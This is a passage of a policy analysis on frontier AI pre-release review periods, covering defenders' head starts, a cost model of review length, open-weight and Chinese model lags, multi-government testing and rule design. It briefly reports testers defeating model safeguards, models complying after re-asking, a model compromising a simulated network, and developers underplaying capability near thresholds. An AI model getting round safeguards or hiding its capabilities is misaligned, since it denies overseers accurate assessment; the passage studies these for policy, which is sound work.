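A more capable model also has more unknown abilities, and results from earlier models are less useful for predicting what it can do. The earlier estimates of testing time therefore rose with capability, although testing during training can shorten the wait before release.

Amodei adds that researchers can now make better use of extra time. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so there was little to study. Current models do both, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he is arguing for slowing development by a year or more, which is very different from adding a few weeks to each review.

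A longer review helps least against the danger that a model escapes its developer's control. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two sources of this danger. One builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in use. The other comes from each step to a stronger model, however slowly the developer takes it. During a review, the first source remains if the company's staff keep using the model, and the second remains if they use it to train a successor.

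### Time for defenders

Defenders can use a review period to repair their systems before attackers get the model, and they need a head start because their job takes longer. An attacker who finds a software flaw only has to write code that exploits it, while the software's maker has to write, test and release a patch and then wait for users to install it. For this reason, researchers who find a flaw usually give the maker 90 days to fix it before they publish it, and sometimes wait 30 more.

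*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the release of AI models, using a game in which a developer decides when defenders and attackers get a new model. If both get it on the same day, or both keep the older model, neither has a head start and the attackers' task is still shorter. Defenders do best when they get the model first, because they benefit from how much better their tools are than the attackers'. The size of this benefit is uncertain, since the researchers took their estimates of each side's abilities from a panel of AI models.

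The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 put this idea into practice. According to Landolt and colleagues, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the public could use it. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries on 2 June. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.

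The first partners therefore had about two months before the public got Fable 5, and the later ones had a week. Their head start over attackers was probably longer, because Fable 5's safeguards were meant to stop attackers from using its cyber abilities. The 271 repairs are good evidence that a partner can use the time well, but nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would have found.

Patches can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maker fixed, then attack users who have not installed the patch. Landolt and colleagues report that this used to take days or weeks and now takes hours. A head start is therefore most useful if it lasts until users have installed the patches.

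In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous ability appearing in a frontier model and becoming widely available. She argues that governments can't keep such an ability rare for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming computer only a couple of years later. She wants society to use this buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build better defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment.

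Other papers support this approach. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more attention to adaptation alongside limits on what models can do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that restricting access is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

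A review period can provide only a small part of Toner's buffer. Thirty extra days may let a browser maker fix hundreds of flaws, but nobody can develop a vaccine or replace a hospital's old computers in a month. Toner points out that the buffer can start earlier if researchers forecast a dangerous ability before it arrives. For biological threats, a forecast a year ahead would probably help far more than another month before release. She also warns that very fast progress could make the buffer too short, and she is less hopeful that adaptation would work against loss of control.

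The length of a head start matters less than how fast each side moves during it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates the chance that a defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute for the model and before its public release:

chance = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which capable attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders take about 146 days on average and attackers a little over a year. A 30-day head start works 18% of the time, a 90-day one 42%, and a one-year one 70%. If defenders instead need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start works only 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would hardly do better.

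Capability affects this formula only through the two rates. Two equally capable models could deserve very different waiting periods if defenders need only weeks to repair the flaws one model finds but years to prepare for the other. Commey therefore considers a capability threshold a sensible trigger for stricter control but an incomplete rule.

### What people lose by waiting

A model that can do more harm can usually do more good as well. Better reasoning can help a chemist find a drug or a poison, and skill at finding software flaws helps developers as well as attackers. Amodei, who favours slowing down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a treatment that saves 100 lives a day arrives 60 days late, the delay causes 6,000 more deaths.

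But a 60-day delay to a model rarely delays a treatment by 60 days. Scientists can keep working with the previous model, and Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. The loss is more immediate for software, where a better model can save people time on the day they get it. A government can also let selected researchers use a model during its review, though this increases the number of people who might leak or misuse it.

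Defenders who are not among the chosen partners also lose the tool. Large software companies and banks are likely to be chosen, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may not be. Commey points out that a state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal a model or get a comparable one elsewhere. If these attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders, a longer restriction delays the defenders more. It still keeps the model from less skilled attackers, who may be far more numerous.

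Some dangers also appear only when many people use a model. Others may be discovered only because new people look for them, as when Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Staged release is the best way to handle this because it lets officials learn from real use while fewer people can do damage.

Testers also tend to find the easy flaws first, so they find less with each extra day. Nobody has published measurements of how quickly the rate of discovery falls for frontier models. AISI's experts needed only six hours to defeat GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, so the first days of a review can be very productive. Few flaws may remain after a month, but they could include the most serious ones, because a skilled attacker with more time than the testers might still find them.

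Extra time helps little if nobody has a test that can find the danger. Running AISI's attacks for another 60 days would not have shown whether Mythos Preview could break into hardened networks, because the practice networks had no active defenders. Officials could use the extra time to build a better test, but that would delay the release for work they could have done before the model arrived.

### A simple model of the best length

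These arguments come down to how much harm a day of waiting prevents and what it costs, which a simple model can make exact. All the numbers in it are illustrative. H is the expected harm if the developer releases the model immediately, c is the cost of each day of delay, and k is the daily rate at which testing, repairs and defenders' work reduce the remaining harm. After t days:

total cost = H e^(−kt) + ct

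Waiting pays as long as one more day prevents more harm than it costs. The best length is therefore:

t* = ln(kH / c) / k, if kH is greater than c

If kH is less than c, even the first day costs more than it prevents, and the best length is zero.

Suppose H is $10 billion, which could represent a 5% chance of $200 billion in damage. Suppose also that c is $50 million, equivalent to a million workers each losing $50 a day, and that k is 0.05, so the remaining harm halves every 14 days. The first day of review then prevents about $500 million in harm, ten times what it costs. By day 46, the remaining harm has fallen to $1 billion, and another day would prevent about $50 million in harm, the same amount as it costs.

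| Case | H | c | k | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $10 billion | $50 million | 0.05 | 46 days |
| Ten times the harm | $100 billion | $50 million | 0.05 | 92 days |
| Ten times the harm, three times the daily cost | $100 billion | $150 million | 0.05 | 70 days |
| Ten times the harm and the daily cost | $100 billion | $500 million | 0.05 | 46 days |
| Slower progress | $10 billion | $50 million | 0.025 | 64 days |
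| Very slow progress | $10 billion | $50 million | 0.006 | 30 days |

The best review length rises with the logarithm of harm. If H doubles, testers need another 14 days to halve the remaining harm and bring it back to where it was. If H rises from $10 billion to $100 billion, they need a little over three more halvings, which adds 46 days and doubles the best length to 92. A rule that made the period proportional to harm would require 460 days, and each day after the first 92 would cost more than the harm it prevented.

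The best review length also depends on the ratio of harm to the benefits lost per day of waiting, so a more capable model should wait longer only if capability raises the harm faster than the benefits. If both rise tenfold, the best length stays at 46 days, though the total at stake is ten times as large.

When testing is harder (a lower k), the best review may be longer or shorter. Halving k from 0.05 to 0.025 lengthens it to 64 days, because testers need more time to do work that is still worthwhile. The best length peaks at about 74 days, when k is 0.0136 and the first day of review prevents about 2.7 times as much harm as a day's delay causes. Below that, the best length falls because each day of testing achieves too little, and it reaches zero when k is 0.005.

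A model can still be dangerous when the best review length is zero. The full $10 billion of expected harm remains, but waiting is a poor way to reduce it. Officials would do better to restrict the dangerous features, find a better test or, if they have the power, refuse the release.

The same model gives the cost of choosing the wrong period:

| Review period | Total cost if H is $10 billion | Total cost if H is $100 billion |
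|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $5.7 billion | $50.4 billion |
| 30 days | $3.7 billion | $23.8 billion |
| 46 days | $3.3 billion | $12.3 billion |
| 90 days | $4.6 billion | $5.6 billion |

For the more dangerous model, stopping the review too early costs far more than continuing it too long. In this example, if a government reviews one model of each kind and must use the same period for both, the best choice is 80 days, which costs $10.0 billion in total. Separate periods of 46 and 92 days would cost $8.9 billion, about 11% less. A single 30-day period would cost $27.5 billion, nearly three times as much as the 80-day period.

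### What the model leaves out

Some flaws can't be fixed in any review. If half of the $10 billion in expected harm comes from such flaws, the best review length falls from 46 days to 32, because waiting reduces only the other half. The $5 billion in expected harm from unfixable flaws is a reason to restrict the model or refuse its release.

The model also assumes that the remaining harm falls at a constant percentage rate. Suppose that $8 billion of it comes from flaws that are easy to find, where the harm halves every 7 days, and $2 billion from hard ones, where it halves every 100 days. The best review length is then about 30 days. By then, testers have removed 95% of the harm from the easy flaws but only 19% from the hard ones. Better methods for finding the hard flaws would help much more than a longer wait.

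Learning after release shortens the best review period, because the developer will repair some missed flaws before they do much damage. If the developer can prevent 80% of the expected harm by fixing problems as users report them, only $2 billion of harm depends on the review, and the best length is 14 days. For an open-weight model, H stays close to its full value.

Catastrophes are the hardest part to include. Suppose a model could cause $1 trillion in damage, and experts can't say whether the chance is 0.1% or 10%. If it is 0.1%, the expected harm is $1 billion and the best review length is zero days. If it is 10%, the expected harm is $100 billion and the best length is 92 days. If officials consider the two equally likely, the average harm is $50.5 billion and the best length is 78 days. Uncertainty favours a longer review here because the 10% case accounts for almost all of the average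 harm.

Even that calculation gives a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion the same weight as a certain loss of $10 billion. Most governments would pay extra to avoid the risk of the larger loss, and there is no agreed price for human extinction. The model is more useful for comparing the reasons for a longer or shorter review period than for calculating an exact number of days.

### Economic theories of how fast to adopt

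Economists have studied the broader problem of how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some industries can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's quality. Society learns about the risk only by waiting, and each year without a disaster lowers its estimate of that risk.

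Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage. If the damage would exceed the benefits, adoption should eventually be slower when the technology improves faster, because faster improvement makes a later disaster worse and a short delay less important compared with the large gains still to come. If the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

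In their example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and a disaster would take an average of 20 years to appear. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. These figures are very sensitive to the 4% discount rate, at which the model reduces the value of later years. At that rate, permanent damage that starts at $1 a year is worth about $71 today if it grows by 2.6% a year and $500 if it grows by 3.8%.

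This is the best-known theoretical support for more caution with faster-improving technology, but it is little help in judging a review that lasts weeks. With their numbers, 30 days without incident would lower the estimated chance of disaster from 20% to 19.9%, and 90 days would lower it to 19.8%. Their result supports opening a powerful model to low-risk uses first. They propose a version of this in which the government lets industries with little potential for harm adopt the technology freely and makes the others wait.

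*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) is a reply to an earlier version of their paper. Gans argues that the case for delay depends on assuming that society can learn about harms without using the technology. His model has two periods, and wider use in the first makes it more likely that any harm is discovered before the second.

For example, suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 40% chance of also doing damage of 3 in each, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Using it for one period has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so a planner who could learn nothing would reject it. But full use in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and the planner continues only if it isn't. This adds a 60% chance of gaining another 0.9, which raises the total expected value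 to −0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.34, so early use is worthwhile.

If society can't stop using the technology, the same early use has an expected value of −0.38, and even a limited trial doesn't pay with these numbers. Gans compares the best level of early use with what a planner would choose if nobody could learn anything:

| How society learns | Users can stop | Users can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit; faster if the planner expects a net harm but could still change its mind |
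| By testing it elsewhere | No change | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit; no change if it expects a net harm |

Pre-release review is close to what Gans calls "lab learning", in which testers look for harms before wider use. He treats the quality of those tests as fixed, so his analysis can't show how many days they need. But it suggests that an AI model should spend less time in review if the developer can withdraw it and the remaining questions are about how people will use it. That argument is much weaker for a danger that could cause irreversible harm the first time it appears.

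Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a company knows at least as much as the regulator and may care too little about harm to others, and nobody can reverse an increase in the technology's scale. They prove that a cap on scale that changes as evidence arrives gives the regulator the best worst-case result. For AI models, this is closer to a staged release than to one long wait, since officials could allow more users whenever the evidence improved and hold the number steady when it didn't.

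Gan asks instead how much safety research can achieve during a delay. In his main scenario, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops AI as usual. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, at a cost of 13% of the value of the company's services over five years. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so he bases the scenario on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. At the productivity he considers most consistent with those judgements, halving the danger takes 2.9 months with all the company's computing power, so a 30-day delay would remove only about a fifth of the danger.

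## Rivals, open-weight models and several governments

A government can delay only the models that developers submit to it. If a rival skips the review and releases an equally capable model first, attackers can use that one, and the developer that waited loses customers with little gain in safety. Critics argue that making the most capable models wait longest would let companies that skip review take the lead, especially Chinese ones. The strength of this objection depends on how far behind those companies are and what kind of lead a delay reduces.

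### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so estimates of the two lags largely describe the same models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months in May 2026, compared with about three in October 2025. The gap was eight points on its capabilities index, which Epoch AI likens to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for cyber abilities alone, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

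The UK's AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model with the most similar test results and counting the months between the two release dates. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on short cyber tasks. On simulated company networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. That makes the lag 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. AISI warns that this lag doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

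US testers reached similar figures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matches the model's cyber abilities to those of Opus 4.6, but its general abilities to those of GPT-5.2, which came out six months before GLM-5.2. In May, CAISI had placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind the leading American models.

A model can be near the frontier at one task and far behind at another. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was far behind the strongest models at hacking. In 41 attempts to exploit known browser flaws, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models succeeded in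 20 on average. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 also fell from third to ninth in a general ranking by mid-September, as American companies released newer models.

The choice of test can raise or lower the estimated gap. According to *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. But in November, the security firm A Security had seven models look for flaws it had planted in web applications, and two Chinese open-weight models matched or beat all five American ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run. The firm tested no Anthropic model, and its own software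 organised the search, so the result is weak evidence of who leads in unaided attacks.

The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests it could reach nine months, because the United States has tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and American developers have made their models harder to copy. This is a forecast, and nobody has measured a lag that long since the rules changed.

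### What a release delay uses up

Four months is about 120 days. If rivals keep to their own schedule, each day of delay in releasing a US model shortens its public lead by a day. The table also gives the shares for a 195-day lead, the middle of Epoch's cyber estimate, and for the nine-month forecast.

| Review period | Share of a 120-day lead | Share of a 195-day lead | Share of a 270-day lead |
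|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25% | 15% | 11% |
| 90 days | 75% | 46% | 33% |
| 180 days | 150% | 92% | 67% |

If an American model has a 120-day lead, a 180-day review would delay its release until 60 days after the rival's equivalent comes out. The estimated reviews of 12, 40 and 70 days for the three example models would use up 10%, 33% and 58% of that lead. Even the model that might do severe harm, which has the longest review, would reach the public 50 days before an equivalent.

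These losses don't accumulate from one model to the next. If every US model waits 30 days, the lead shrinks from 120 days to 90 and stays there, unless models have to queue for testers.

The calculation also assumes that rivals learn nothing from the US release. The Straits Times reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of improper distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The FBI, the NSA and CISA made a similar accusation against Chinese developers in September, though several leading Chinese companies deny relying on the method. A company can't distil a model before it can use it, so a delay to the American release may delay the Chinese copy too. If L is the original lead in days, D the delay and s the share of the delay that carries over to the rival:

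remaining public lead = L − (1 − s) × D

With a 120-day lead, a 90-day review leaves 30 days if s is zero, 75 days if it is a half, and all 120 days if the rival depends entirely on the US release. Nobody has published a measurement of s. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weakness at cyber exploits. If so, distillation transfers general skill better than it transfers the abilities that a review is meant to find.

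A company's lead in developing models can differ from its lead in releasing them. Suppose a US company finishes a model 60 days before releasing it, and a Chinese company finishes an equivalent 20 days before its own release. If the US release comes 120 days earlier, the US company finished its model 160 days earlier. A 90-day review would cut the release lead to 30 days, but the development lead would still be 160 days. The US government would have the model from the first day of the review, so its head start in cyber defence or espionage would not shrink either.

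A release delay can still slow development indirectly, because the company earns less from its newest model, learns less from customers and has to lend engineers to the testers. But a government that wants to protect the development lead should worry more about postponed training runs and waits before research use, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, than about the date of public release.

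### The argument from competition

Amodei accepts that competition limits how far American companies can slow down. He writes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if the Americans slow down by more than their lead, so he wants export controls and protection against distillation to make that lead as large as possible.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the United States would consider any lead large enough to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and none had a clear answer. Qian argues that fear of losing matters more in this debate than the measured gap, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent objection to any limit on speed. Officials who rely on the competition argument could answer this criticism by naming a lead at which they would accept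 a longer review.

David Sacks objects to any licensing office for AI. In August 2026 he called the idea "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with long waits. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his argument that models would queue for testing and approval, and that the United States would handicap itself against China, which would not accept the same constraints. Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply.

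Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, and that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. He grants that big chains find compliance easier, but thinks the public is still better off with the rules. On China, he points out that some of its AI laws are already stricter than American ones, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

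The restaurant comparison fairly answers the claim that regulation destroys competition, but restaurants don't lose customers to uninspected ones abroad. Kahn's point about Chinese law is stronger, since developers there must complete a filing before launching a public chatbot, though officials mainly check for prohibited content. He doesn't answer the worry about queues. Five developers releasing at Anthropic's recent pace would have about four models in a 30-day review at any time. If the testing centre could handle only two at once, a backlog would form, as Sacks predicts, and models would have to wait under a licence but not under the present voluntary framework.

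### The open-weight exemption

The US framework invites developers to submit closed models, which they could still withdraw after release, but exempts open-weight ones, which nobody can recall.

One reason for exempting open-weight models from vetting is that they are less capable. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the framework as an attempt to control security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technology race to China. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wants to support American open-source AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open-weight models help AI's long-term development and security.

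AISI lists several benefits of open-weight models, though it also stresses the dangers. Users can run a model on their own computers without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research needs access to the parameters. Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

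The US government can't make a Chinese company delay a release, so if only American developers of open-weight models submitted to review, users could download a Chinese model while the American models were being reviewed.

The first argument against the exemption is that the safeguards on these models achieve little. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved writing exploits. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's tasks, testers could usually get it to comply by asking again. Kimi K3 took over AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it. Stronger refusal training would not help much either, because users can remove it.

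Epoch gave GLM-5.3, a model behind the frontier, security fixes that Mozilla had published as code but not yet sent to Firefox users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Even people who install updates promptly are exposed to such attacks until the fixes reach them.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. Hospitals, for example, can't keep up with a ransomware gang that changes its tactics in a week. Amodei also opposes the exemption and wants compulsory reviews for both kinds of model.

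The lower capability of open-weight models is a weak reason for a separate exemption, because a capability threshold would already leave the weaker ones out. The exemption would matter only for open-weight models that cross the threshold, and those are the ones whose mistaken release would be most dangerous. The practical argument is stronger, but it depends on a Chinese equivalent being available. If an American company were about to publish the parameters of a model much more capable than anything people could already download, a review would delay attackers' access to an ability they could not get elsewhere.

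Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American reports, adds that officials may review open-weight models later if there is a breakthrough in their capabilities. That could be too late for the model that makes the breakthrough, since people might download it before officials discover what it can do.

Kimi K3's release suggests that a better time to test an open-weight model is after the developer offers it on its own servers and before it publishes the parameters. Moonshot began hosting the model on 16 July and planned to publish the parameters by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint results on 23 July. Eleven days were enough for only a few cyber tests, but a developer could leave a longer gap. Customers could use the model while testers examined it, and the developer could still withdraw it if the testers found a serious problem.

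### Small and large developers

Amodei says that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models.

Exempting developers by revenue can give different results from exempting them by capability. According to CAISI, Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, far below the $500 million at which California's heaviest duties begin. In June 2026 the company released what was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world. An exemption based on revenue would have covered Z.ai, but one based on capability might not have.

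Capability levels spare most small developers, because few of them make frontier models, but they can place a heavy burden on one that does. Suppose a review costs a developer $5 million in staff time and computing. That is nearly 5% of Z.ai's revenue in 2025, but less than 0.01% of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was reportedly earning by August 2026. A large company can sell its older models while the new one is under review, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell. The government could reduce this burden by paying for the testing, without letting a dangerous model through.

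Unpublished rules create a different advantage for large companies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations about the August framework. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which warns that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench their models and lead to regulatory capture. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) emphasises that companies that have read the rules can prepare, while the others have to guess.

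Because the review is voluntary, a company that missed the briefing can ignore it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry fears that such companies won't opt in because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to. Companies that already had testing agreements probably needed the document least, since Semafor expected it to mirror evaluations already under way.

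Semafor argues in defence of secrecy that the government would naturally want to keep what it learns about offensive cyber abilities private. This justifies hiding the test tasks and results, but not the deadline, the eligibility rules or the way to apply. The coalition accepts in its letter that officials may withhold some parts for national security.

Large companies could also gain influence over the tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent agency that would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms largely regulate themselves. AI companies know the models best, but if the largest ones dominated the agency, they could choose tests that they already run and newcomers do not.

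### Reviews by several governments

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, drawing on Politico, reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published.

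AISI had already missed the chance to test Mythos 5.1 earlier that month. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to that model. But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either officials did not apply the policy to Astra, or the US agencies finished early enough to leave AISI time to test it.

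If each government wants 30 days and the developer waits for both, the order of the reviews matters a great deal.

| Arrangement | Total wait | Share of a 120-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviews in parallel | 30 days | 25% |
| Second review starts on day 10 | 40 days | 33% |
| Two reviews in sequence | 60 days | 50% |
| Three reviews in sequence | 90 days | 75% |

Reviewing in sequence also delays repairs. Suppose the British testers find a flaw on the 25th day of their review, the developer needs three days to fix it, and both governments then need three days to retest the model. If the reviews run in parallel, the model is ready on day 31. If the British go second, it is ready on day 61, and the American testers have to retest a model they finished reviewing a month earlier.

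A developer is unlikely to wait another 30 days for a foreign institute that can't delay the release. The second government then gets less time to test the model, or none, which appears to have happened in September. This spares customers a longer wait, but the developer loses a second set of testers who might have found what the first set missed. Britain also loses warning of attacks that its hospitals and banks may face.

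The US government has a reason to test a new model first. The model may find flaws that American agencies want to repair, or use for espionage, before anyone else learns of them. That could justify a few days alone for classified tests, but it is a poor reason to exclude a close ally for the whole 30 days, especially from tests of biological risks or safeguards.

Under mutual recognition, each government would accept at least some of the other's test results instead of repeating the work. Both would have to confirm that they were testing the same version of the model, with the same filters and tools. They would also have to agree on capability levels and on how hard testers must try, at minimum, to elicit a model's capabilities. Each would need to see the other's methods and raw results, which requires the developer's consent and staff with security clearance. They would also need a rule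 for disagreements, such as using the higher capability level until they retest the model together.

Each country would probably still test some things itself. Britain might want to know how a model performs against software its health service uses, and could check that in a few days while relying on American results for the rest.

The two institutes published preliminary results from their joint test of Kimi K3 seven days after the model came out, which is evidence that they can already work together quickly. The case was politically easy because the model was Chinese and already available. With an unreleased American model, the US government would have to share early knowledge of an ability it might prefer to keep to itself, and the developer would have to trust a second government with its secrets.

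## Writing the rule

A government that reviews frontier models, alone or with allies, needs a rule for when a developer may release a model. It can set the same review period for every model or longer periods for higher capability levels. It can also hold each model, with no fixed period, until the developer shows that its safeguards work. Another option is to limit how much more capable each release may be than the last and how soon it may follow.

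The table shows how the four designs apply to the three example models. Tests take an estimated 12 days for the small update (A), 40 for the clear advance (B) and 70 for the model that might cause severe harm (C).

| Design | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One period of 30 days | Waits 18 days after its tests end | Tests stop 10 days too soon | Tests stop 40 days too soon |
| Periods of 14, 45 and 90 days | 2 days spare | 5 days spare | 20 days spare |
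| Release when safeguards work | Day 12 if they pass first time | Day 40 if they pass first time | Day 70 if they pass first time |
| At most one index point per 20 days | No wait after its tests | No wait after its tests | Waits 70 days after its tests |

### One fixed period

A single review period is easy to plan around. It also gives a developer less reason to make a model look weak, because every covered model waits equally long. This matters a great deal when the tests depend on the developer's cooperation.

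But a single fixed review period suits few models. Suppose a developer releases ten models a year: seven small updates like A, two models like B and one like C. With a 30-day period, the small updates wait a total of 126 days after their tests end, while the other three models lose a total of 60 days of testing. A 70-day period would leave time for every test, but the small updates would wait a total of 406 days after theirs end.

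The June order avoids the idle wait because its 30 days are a maximum. In principle, a 90-day maximum could suit all three models, with model A finishing its review on day 12. That works only if officials end the review once testing is done, and the record of drug reviews suggests that they often decide close to the deadline, however long the review period is.

An overseer can check whether the review period is the right length by comparing the date testers finished with the date the period ended. If testers finish small updates in two weeks but their reports on the strongest models list unfinished tests, the period is too long for the updates and too short for the strongest models. If nearly every review ends in the last few days of the period, testers are probably stretching the work to fit the time allowed.

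### Periods that rise with capability

With periods of 14, 45 and 90 days, testers can finish their work on all three models. The ten models above would wait 278 days in total, compared with 300 under the fixed 30-day period. The total falls even though C waits three times as long, because most of the models are small updates.

The lowest level has the least spare time. Two more rounds of testing would take A a day past its limit, while B has time for exactly one more. C could have two more rounds without delay because its 60-day human study would still be running.

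This design depends on officials putting models in the right level. If they place C in level 2, its developer saves 45 days and the testers have 25 days too few. The developer could get this result by making little effort to draw out the model's capabilities, and officials under pressure to move quickly might not check carefully. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own thresholds. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Holden Karnofsky, one of the originators of the company's safety policy, wrote that its commitments had created pressure to underplay capability in internal risk assessments.

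Scores bunched just below a threshold would be a warning sign. If level 3 starts at 20 break-ins out of 40, and eight of the last ten models scored between 15 and 19 while none scored between 20 and 24, the pattern is unlikely to be chance. An overseer could also give a random sample of level 1 models the full tests and count how many belonged at a higher level.

When officials move a model to a higher level, they should count the longer review period from the original start date. If they moved model B to level 3 on day 30 and started a new 90-day period, it would wait 120 days instead of 90.

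### Release when the safeguards work

If release depends on showing that the safeguards meet a stated standard, a developer that prepares well can finish early, so it has a reason to do the work before the review starts. Requiring a fixed number of days instead doesn't make a model safe.

The developer can't know when the review will finish, though. Suppose each attack on C's safeguards takes 10 days, each repair takes another 10, and the safeguards pass half the time. The 70 days include the first attack, so each failure adds 20 days and the average review lasts 90. But there is a 1 in 8 chance of at least three failures, which would take the review to 130 days or more. If the safeguards pass only one time in ten, the average is 250 days.

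Weak safeguards can also pass by luck if a developer repeats the test enough times. If weak safeguards have a 5% chance of passing each test, a developer that tries ten times without improving them has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The rule should therefore require a longer test after each failure.

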